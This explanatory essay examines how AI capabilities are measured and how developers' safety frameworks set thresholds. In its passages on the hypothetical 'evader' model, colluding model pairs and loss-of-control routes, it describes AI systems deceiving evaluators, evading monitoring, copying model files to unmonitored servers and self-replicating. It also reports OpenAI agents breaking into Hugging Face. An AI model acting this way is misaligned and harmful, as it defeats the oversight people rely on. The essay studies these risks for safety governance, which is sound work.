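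### Why training produces uneven skills

Much of the unevenness comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can run the code or check the answer within seconds. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

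*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes rapid gains on checkable questions during 2025. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% in under a year, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from 5% to 25%. These figures don't show whether skills that are harder to check grew more slowly. Benchmark makers have also measured those skills less, because they prefer tasks that a program can score.

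OpenAI's records of its own research work only partly fit this explanation. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives agents' success rates between August and October 2026 as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. The lowest figure was 25%, for code that serves models to users.

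If checkability alone determined the order of this list, communication would be near the bottom, because no program can reliably grade an explanation, and code for serving models would be near the top, because a program can measure its speed and compare its output. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty.

### Tests of judgement

The November 2026 report for METR by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

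Models seem to be improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the absence of any useful design, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert graders are expensive and can disagree, so a threshold for judgement might depend on a few graders' opinions.

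OpenAI's researchers also saw judgement as a human strength. They told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of its recent models, still came mostly from people. Staff who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, while some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them thought he was better than the models at recognising promising ideas but was not at all confident that this would last. The researchers were assessing their own importance, so they may have been too generous.

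### Progress per dollar

Agents can also do part of a checkable task well and then get stuck. METR (2026) proposed measuring this on optimisation problems with the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the human does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR used a rounded figure of $2,500. If an agent's improvement levels off at g per cent, a person could match it for

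B = $2,500 × g,

so an agent that stalls at 1.2% has an expenditure horizon of $3,000.

Six long runs produced expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, compared with the roughly $250,000 of effort METR estimated that people had put into the contest. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR remeasured them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

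According to METR, this pattern arises because an agent quickly uses up the kinds of improvement it can find, while people keep finding new kinds. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but described most of them as adjustments to settings. Even on a problem with a clear numerical score, the agents were weak at finding original ideas.

GPT-5's result of zero is consistent with its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That much human work would cost about $340 and produce a speedup of only 0.14%, which is probably too small to detect. METR also tested only agents working alone, so the results do not show how much the agents could help a human researcher.

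The expenditure horizon has two weaknesses as a trigger. First, it depends on the estimate of what improvements cost people. If a 1% speedup really costs people $5,000, the agent that stalls at 1.2% has a horizon of $6,000, although it is no better than before. A rule based on the percentage improvement would avoid most of this error. Second, the horizon is undefined once agents can continue improving at least as cheaply as people, because the two curves then never cross. METR points out that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, so a trigger would have to treat an undefined horizon as the highest possible value.

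### A profile with ten scores

Anyone who replaces a headline number with a profile must first decide which abilities to include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives an AI system up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human test scores.

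| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

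The total more than doubled, but three abilities did not improve at all. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It scores zero on memory because developers build models that do not normally keep learning from experience after training. The reason is not that memory is hard to check, since a program can easily test whether a model remembers a list. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many models rely on very long inputs or outside databases instead.

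Reynolds also objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points for it, even if it can't retain anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe deficit in one ability should lower the total more, and varies an exponent p in the calculation. With scores s₁ to s₁₀, a standard formula of this kind is

total = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

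At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. At p = 0.5 it scores 49%, and as p approaches zero its score falls to zero because its memory score is zero. The choice of p determines how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

For safety purposes, a weakness matters only if it is hard to work around. A user can give a model a file of notes to read at the start of each session, which restores some of the missing memory without retraining. An all-of rule, which triggers safeguards only when every score is high enough, could therefore miss a model that has a low memory score but already has a good substitute for memory.

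These ten abilities also poorly match the ones that matter for loss of control. Planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) are only two of the five parts of the reasoning score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to act without continual instructions.

### Capabilities that matter for control

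METR's time horizon covers long tasks but leaves out other important features of an attempt to escape control. METR, quoted in Transformer, says its original tasks differed from real ones in that none involved other autonomous agents and very few punished mistakes. A model trying to evade oversight would face people and monitoring software working against it, and a single mistake might expose it.

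The eight properties that Uuk and colleagues graded come from published accounts of how loss of control could happen. The table gives a typical test of each, followed by the team's rating of the evidence. These ratings are not probabilities.

| Property | Typical test | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Give the model a complex goal and see how far it gets without help | Weakly plausible, from narrow experiments |
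| Autonomous replication | Have it obtain computing power, copy model files and start the copy in a closed environment | Speculative, because two studies disagree |
| Persuasion | Compare people's opinions before and after a conversation | Weakly plausible, from narrow experiments |
| Situational awareness | Ask the model about itself and see whether it uses the information | Weakly implausible, though memorised answers confuse the results |
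| Strategic deception | Put the model's goal in conflict with its instructions and look for concealment | Weakly plausible, from seven assessments, often with artificial prompts |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Change the environment after training and see which goal the model pursues | Weakly plausible, from narrow experiments |
| Reward hacking | Give it a task with a flawed scoring program | Weakly plausible, from two studies that agree but found low rates |
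| Self-preservation | Tell the model that its operators will shut it down or replace it | Weakly plausible, from narrow experiments |

The last three properties are mainly propensities, so they do not belong in a capability profile. Deception is partly a capability and partly a propensity. Other analyses add offensive hacking and AI research, for which evaluators have better-developed tests.

Three reviewers assessed whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full range and was likely to predict behaviour in the real world. No study did well on the last criterion. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because nobody could responsibly release a model to see whether it copies itself across the internet. Evaluators can instead test each step of self-replication separately in a closed environment, but success at every step does not show that the model could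 combine them against real defences.

Some of the weakest measurements in a profile designed for loss of control would therefore be of the capabilities that matter most. The time horizon is less relevant to control, but METR has tested it on many more tasks and models.

### A coder and an evader

Two hypothetical models are scored from 0 to 100 on three skills that matter for control. The thresholds are 40 hours for the time horizon and 60 for each skill.

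| Model | Time horizon | Situational awareness | Deception | Evading monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100 hours | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Evader | 4 hours | 80 | 75 | 70 |

A trigger based on the time horizon fires for the coder but not the evader. A rule that requires at least one capability in the profile to reach its threshold fires for both, and a rule that requires all of them to do so fires for neither.

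Suppose copying a model's files to an unmonitored server would take a skilled person two hours. With a slope of 0.7 on METR's curve, the evader has a 67% chance of completing the work and the coder has a 98% chance. But the evader can also recognise when people are watching and hide what it has done, while monitors would probably notice what the coder did. The evader is therefore more worrying, even though its time horizon is only a tenth of the threshold.

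Flagging the coder may still be right, because a model that completes 100-hour programming tasks could speed up AI research. But the coder needs safeguards such as protection against theft and close monitoring of its use in research, while the evader needs tight limits on its permissions and monitoring that it cannot fool. A headline number can't show which safeguards a model needs, even when it triggers a response at the right time.

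### Whether one number can stand in for the rest

A defender of headline numbers can reply that models like the evader may never appear, because strong models tend to be strong on most tests. None of the ten AGI scores dropped from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and newer models were better than older ones at designing evaluations and speeding up NanoGPT. If control-relevant skills follow the same pattern, a developer could watch the headline number and measure the full profile only when that number nears a danger level.

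METR's (2026) note on measures of model ability describes an ideal case in which an agent's time horizon is the same on every kind of task. Evaluators could then use it to predict the agent's performance on a new task without testing it. Horizons actually differ greatly between domains, but a single metric could still work. If a skill always led or lagged the headline number by a constant amount, a developer could adjust the threshold for that skill.

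The remaining difficulty is how much individual models depart from the pattern. If the headline number has a correlation of r with a control-relevant skill, and that skill's scores have a standard deviation of σ, the typical prediction error is

σ√(1 − r²).

Suppose σ is 20 points and the best models gain 15 points a year on the skill. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of models will score less than 1.645σ above their prediction. To miss no more than 5% of models at the cut-off, the trigger must fire when the predicted score is 1.645σ below the danger level. The table shows the consequences.

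| Correlation | Typical error | Safety margin | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 points | 10 points | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 14 points | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 12 points | 20 points | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 17 points | 28 points | 23 months |

This margin is in addition to the time needed to build safeguards. With a correlation of 0.95, a developer might accept the margin in return for a simple rule. At 0.5, the trigger would fire almost two years early for a typical model, which would create strong pressure to ignore it.

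The Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon have a correlation of about 0.92, the only such correlation that is already fairly well known. But both measures rely heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement provides little evidence about deception or evading monitoring.

To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same recent models, from several developers, on both the headline measure and the control-relevant skills, and put similar effort into eliciting each model's best performance. They should also publish the prediction errors.

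Twenty models would give only a rough answer. A measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the safety margin in the example could be between 10 and 22 months of progress. The order in which models crossed the thresholds would also be useful evidence. A single model that reached the danger level for evading monitoring while its time horizon was still well below the trigger would show that the headline rule could miss a real system. If several generations of models crossed the headline threshold first, the case for using it as a tripwire would be much stronger.

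## Separate thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers already set a separate threshold for each of several dangers, though nobody yet knows how well a headline number predicts the skills that matter for control. These thresholds appear in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve developers had published such a policy by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

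A framework works as a set of if-then rules, with at least one for each danger. The developer never adds the results together, so a model that reaches the biological threshold gets the biological safeguards even if it is weak in other areas.

### The frameworks in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and a fourth concerns automated research.

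The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement partly because it could challenge human control. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At Critical, OpenAI pledged to pause development until it had better controls, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

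OpenAI put several abilities more closely tied to loss of control in a separate group of "research" categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists concealing capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown in this group. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for these abilities, so the triggers were least developed for the abilities most relevant to escaping control.

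Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. According to the previous version, from September 2025, the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to complete a path.

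That version had separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the April update merged the last two. The misalignment levels concern instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out which intermediate steps, such as avoiding oversight, would help it reach its goal.

The table compares the thresholds that bear most directly on loss of control.

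| Threshold | Wording, in brief | Evidence that decides it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system, and it has wide access to sensitive assets and moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so that sabotage leading to catastrophe is plausible | Tests of capability and propensity, and an account of monitoring | Risk Reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
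| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress | The company's judgement of observed or expected progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and reviewed Risk Reports |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months | The company's judgement, with no agreed measure of progress | A pause in development until controls are adequate |
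| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Cybersecurity tests and expert assessments | The same pause |
| Google DeepMind: misalignment and AI research | The smallest set of capabilities that could lead to severe harm by these routes | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment of whether the risk is acceptable | Internal approval before wide release, security measures and monitoring |

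ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, reports that Google DeepMind does not expect the automated monitoring in the last row to remain sufficient if models reach stronger levels of instrumental reasoning. A developer whose models reached those levels would know its old safeguard was inadequate but might not have a new one.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model could cross it without further training if staff gave it more access and relied on it more. Testing at release would miss this, so the company has to track how its models' roles change.

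### The cost of an any-of rule

Within a single threshold, a developer may require several conditions at once, as Anthropic does for misalignment. Across thresholds, however, one is enough to bring in safeguards, which makes the checklist an any-of rule. Each added test gives a harmless model another chance to cross a threshold by mistake. If there are n independent tests and each wrongly flags a share a of harmless models, the share with at least one false alarm is

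1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With six tests that each have a 5% error rate, this is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With twelve, it is 46%.

Real tests overlap, because a model that is good at programming tends to do well in both cybersecurity and AI research. The share of harmless models flagged by at least one of the six tests would be 5% if the same models triggered all of them, and 30% if no model triggered more than one. The 26% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

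Developers could raise each test's cut-off, but they would then miss more dangerous models. The total would return to 5% if each of the six tests wrongly flagged only 0.85% of harmless models. Suppose harmless models' scores follow a bell curve, and models with one dangerous capability score on average three standard deviations higher on the relevant test, with the same spread. Raising the cut-off would then increase the share of these dangerous models that the test misses from 9% to 27%.

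A second round of testing is a better remedy where there is time for it. If a closer examination wrongly confirms one false alarm in five, the false-alarm rate for each danger falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all six falls to about 6%. Anthropic's policy allows for something similar, suggesting that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research might sensibly trigger less demanding safeguards.

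### Safeguards matched to the hazard

A false alarm is also less of a burden if it triggers only one safeguard. If six safeguards each address one danger, then with the error rates above, a harmless model causes an average of 6 × 5% = 0.3 false alarms and gets 0.3 unnecessary safeguards. A single metric with a 5% false-alarm rate that switched on all six would impose the same average burden, but the checklist spreads it across more models in smaller amounts.

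This balance disappears when a safeguard affects all of a developer's work. A pause in development is equally disruptive whichever threshold triggers it. If each of the six thresholds led to a pause, a developer using the checklist would halt work on 26% of harmless models, compared with 5% under the single metric. An any-of rule is therefore easier to defend for filters and access limits than for OpenAI's Critical levels.

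Matching safeguards to specific dangers also makes them more useful when the danger is real. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers. These would do little to stop a model from sabotaging the training of its successor. For that danger, Anthropic recommends dividing up internal access, reviewing code and monitoring what models do inside the company.

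### An outside score for the frameworks

A checklist can give these benefits only if its thresholds are clear enough to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

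Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The team wanted each trigger to have two thresholds, one for an indicator of risk and one for an indicator of how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach its own or the developer must pause. For loss of control, most frameworks described research directions instead of the specific safeguards the team was looking for.

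Part of the problem is that the necessary methods do not exist yet. A framework that combined every company's best practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance from other industries, but that risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that researchers are still developing. If so, pressure on companies will improve their decision procedures sooner than their thresholds.

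These scores cover only what developers wrote, not how they acted, and the team checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. The team also used as its benchmark an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the new study. The results predate the current versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

Even a precisely worded threshold stops working when its tests become too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Passing them was not strong evidence that a given model's risk was high, but Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

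Such a test becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous capability, and all such models pass. If 20% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to 36%. If 90% of harmless models pass, it raises the probability only to 11%. Failing the test would still rule out the capability, but only 9% of all models would fail.

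Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, a slower and more realistic kind of study, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic therefore activated the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution. These included stricter filters and stronger security against theft. In effect, Anthropic no longer needed clear evidence that a model had the capability before applying safeguards, only an inability to rule it out.

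Precautionary activation worked reasonably well in this case because Anthropic could, by its own account, implement the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The same approach would be much harder to sustain for a threshold that required halting development, since work would stop whenever the tests became too easy. Precautionary activation also undermined one purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether it had done so weakened the case.

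Lead time was also difficult to secure. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, because it could not confidently make such predictions with its methods. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A capability that appeared just after one round of testing could then go undetected for almost six months, which would use up most of an eight-month lead time.

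### OpenAI's first Critical model

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August it announced that, given test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical capability.

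The model was Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and said the company was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. OpenAI formally named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later.

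The sequence partly supports both sides of the argument about checklists. The cybersecurity threshold identified a specific danger and led to safeguards that addressed it. But experts outside OpenAI thought an incident had already shown the capability more than a month before the formal designation. Terms such as "well-defended" left room for that disagreement, and OpenAI made the decision.

The threshold was also triggered before OpenAI had decided how to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. A pledge to pause until safeguards are adequate means little without a standard for adequacy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework in August and that its new monitoring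 added about 20% computing overhead. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published version.

### A threshold for self-improvement that nobody can measure

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold has a more basic defect. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the essay proposing a halt at two months of human work, objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" between models. The company also cannot establish that two releases represent equal progress and does not specify how long "several months" is.

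The last omission alone changes the threshold a great deal. At five times the 2024 rate, three months of research produce 15 months of progress, seven months produce almost three years, and a year produces five. The essay estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold is triggered. By contrast, Anthropic's policy requires only a doubling. In its example, if a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

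A superhuman AI research scientist would reach the threshold without the speed test, but OpenAI has not said how it would test for one. The essay adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A vague threshold is more troubling when the company that a pause would hurt is also the only one judging whether the threshold has been reached.

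OpenAI has since shown interest in a numerical scale. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company's proposal of 30 November treats perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for AI. Developers could combine perplexity with other tests to set successive capability thresholds. Before passing the first threshold, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. Such a scale would make the trigger easier to measure, but OpenAI acknowledges that measuring a system's intelligence does not show whether people can control it.

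### From thresholds to written risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because its tests were ambiguous, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single developer might be unable to achieve the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models. For example, a study by the research organisation RAND judged that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

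Anthropic also argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would set the pace of development and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its safety roadmap sets public goals that are not hard commitments.

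Anthropic now justifies its decisions mainly through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In them, the company combines test results with evidence about propensities and safeguards, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

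A written argument suits loss of control better than a pass mark in one respect, because developers can use it to weigh a model's capability against its access and the quality of monitoring. But the argument can look stronger than it is if it treats protections as independent when they aren't. If harm required three protections to fail, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the risk would be one in a thousand. A model able to deceive its evaluators might defeat all three at once, which would make the risk closer to one in ten. Anthropic recognises this danger in its policy, which calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments. The August report already includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment.

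Other developers have taken similar steps. Google DeepMind (2025) describes broad assessments that build on its early-warning tests and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI reported that these requirements slow its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

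### Whether reports weaken commitment

Critics object that a company can always write a report, whereas a fixed threshold might force it to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including the charge that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made anyway, including a delay to Mythos.

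The policy still contains some commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it may not apply in a close race, when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

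Anthropic also makes the decision internally. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve it if the case depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. External reviewers can criticise the reasoning in public but cannot block a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about that company's reliance on internal judgement.

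The old thresholds were less binding than this criticism suggests, since Anthropic could revise them and had to interpret ambiguous results. They had the advantage of fixing a consequence in advance, so outsiders could tell when the company departed from it. A risk report could keep this advantage if the developer committed in advance to a specific delay whenever independent reviewers rejected its case.

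Anthropic's conduct in November shows how much now depends on discretion. Zinner reports that when the company declared its AI research threshold met, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". The safeguards it had planned for that point did not include an automatic pause. Three weeks later it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and postponed training its next model by six weeks, a length nobody could have predicted from the policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

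## Dangers that need several capabilities at once, and when they might arrive

How much protection a six-week delay gives depends on how close the danger is, and some dangers need several capabilities at once. Suppose a model can cause a loss of control only if it can plan long tasks, break into computer systems and hide its actions from monitors. If these capabilities arrive at times T₁, T₂ and T₃, the route to loss of control opens at the latest of the three,

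T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃).

There may be several routes to loss of control, each with its own requirements, and the danger begins when a model or group of models first meets all the requirements of one route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In the gradual kind, people might hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them, which would not require the AI to hack or hide anything.

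### One missing capability as a safety argument

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a particular danger by showing that it lacks just one of the required capabilities. If the danger requires both deception and hacking, and nobody can measure deception well, the developer can rely on hacking tests. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a particular dangerous action. It places them on a scale from basic skills to those close to catastrophe. Companies could use these skills as finer tripwires, and would report each one to government AI institutes as soon as they found it.

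Before testing, the developer should name the capability it expects the model to lack. Suppose three tests each miss 5% of the models that have the capability being tested, and their errors are independent. A developer that relies on one test named in advance will wrongly clear 5% of dangerous models. If it clears any model that fails at least one of the three, it will wrongly clear about 14% (1 − 0.95³). False alarms accumulate in the same way under an any-of rule, where a positive result on any one test triggers safeguards.

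### Substitutes for a missing capability

The safety argument fails if the model can get the missing capability elsewhere. A model that is poor at hacking could download attack software, get help from another model or pay a person. Stix and colleagues allow for this in their "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. A misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one. They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

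Two models can together have a combination of capabilities that neither has alone. In the earlier example, neither the coder nor the evader triggered an all-of rule, because the coder was weak at evading control and the evader could not handle long tasks. If a pair of models can match its stronger member on each capability, these two reach a 100-hour time horizon and scores of 80, 75 and 70 on the control-relevant skills, which is above every threshold.

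That assumption is pessimistic. The models would have to exchange messages, which monitors might notice, and the model evading detection might be unable to hide work that it could not do itself. Still, a developer that runs both models on the same network cannot base its safety case on separate tests.

### A forecast for three capabilities

Suppose three required capabilities have median arrival dates 1, 1.5 and 2.5 years from now, and each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. The probability of arriving by year 2 is 84% for the first, 69% for the second and 31% for the third.

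If the dates are independent, the probability that all three have arrived is 0.84 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 18%. If they are perfectly correlated, the capabilities all come early or late by the same amount, so the third is always last and the probability is 31%.

The table gives the results for three dates. The first figure in each cell assumes independence and the second assumes perfect correlation.

| By year | At least one capability | At least two | All three |
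|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% / 50% | 19% / 31% | 1% / 7% |
| 2 | 97% / 84% | 70% / 69% | 18% / 31% |
| 3 | nearly 100% / 98% | 97% / 93% | 63% / 69% |

An any-of rule will very probably have fired by year 2, usually well before the danger arrives. The probability that it has fired while at least one required capability is still missing is 79% if the arrival dates are independent and 53% if they are perfectly correlated. Firing this early might be acceptable if the rule only triggers extra monitoring, but a pause in development would be hard to sustain for so long.

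An all-of rule with its thresholds at the danger levels triggers on the day the last required capability reaches its danger level, which leaves no time to build safeguards. A developer can gain eight months by setting each threshold eight months' growth below its danger level, however correlated the capabilities are. This works only if growth stays steady, the list of required capabilities is correct and nothing can substitute for a missing one.

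A compromise is to trigger the safeguards when two of the three capabilities have arrived. This always gives a year's warning if the arrival dates are perfectly correlated, but if they are independent, the warning is less than eight months about 37% of the time.

Correlation can therefore matter as much as the median dates. Moving from independence to perfect correlation raises the year-2 probability of danger from 18% to 31%, the same increase as bringing the third capability forward by seven months. The proportional increase is larger for early dates. By year 1, danger is more than six times as likely under perfect correlation as under independence, so a government that multiplies separate forecasts could badly underestimate the chance of an early surprise.

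A substitute has an even larger effect in this example. Suppose a tool or another model could replace the third capability, and the substitute's median arrival date is 1.5 years from now. If all the dates are independent, the probability that either the capability or its substitute is available by year 2 is 79%, and the probability of a complete route by then rises from 18% to 46%.

### Why arrival dates move together

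Real arrival dates are probably correlated, because one large training run tends to improve many skills. AI that speeds up research could also make the remaining capabilities arrive sooner. If the pace of progress doubled after year 1 in the example, the third capability's median would move from 2.5 years to 1.75. Competition for limited computing power works in the opposite direction, because a developer that concentrates on programming may neglect other skills.

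Assuming independence becomes more misleading as the number of required capabilities grows. If a route needs eight capabilities and each has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance of having all eight by then is 17% under independence and 80% under perfect correlation. A forecaster can therefore make almost any danger look unlikely by adding requirements and multiplying their probabilities.

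### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project avoids forecasting every capability separately by predicting when AI could take over a whole job. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones from the automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

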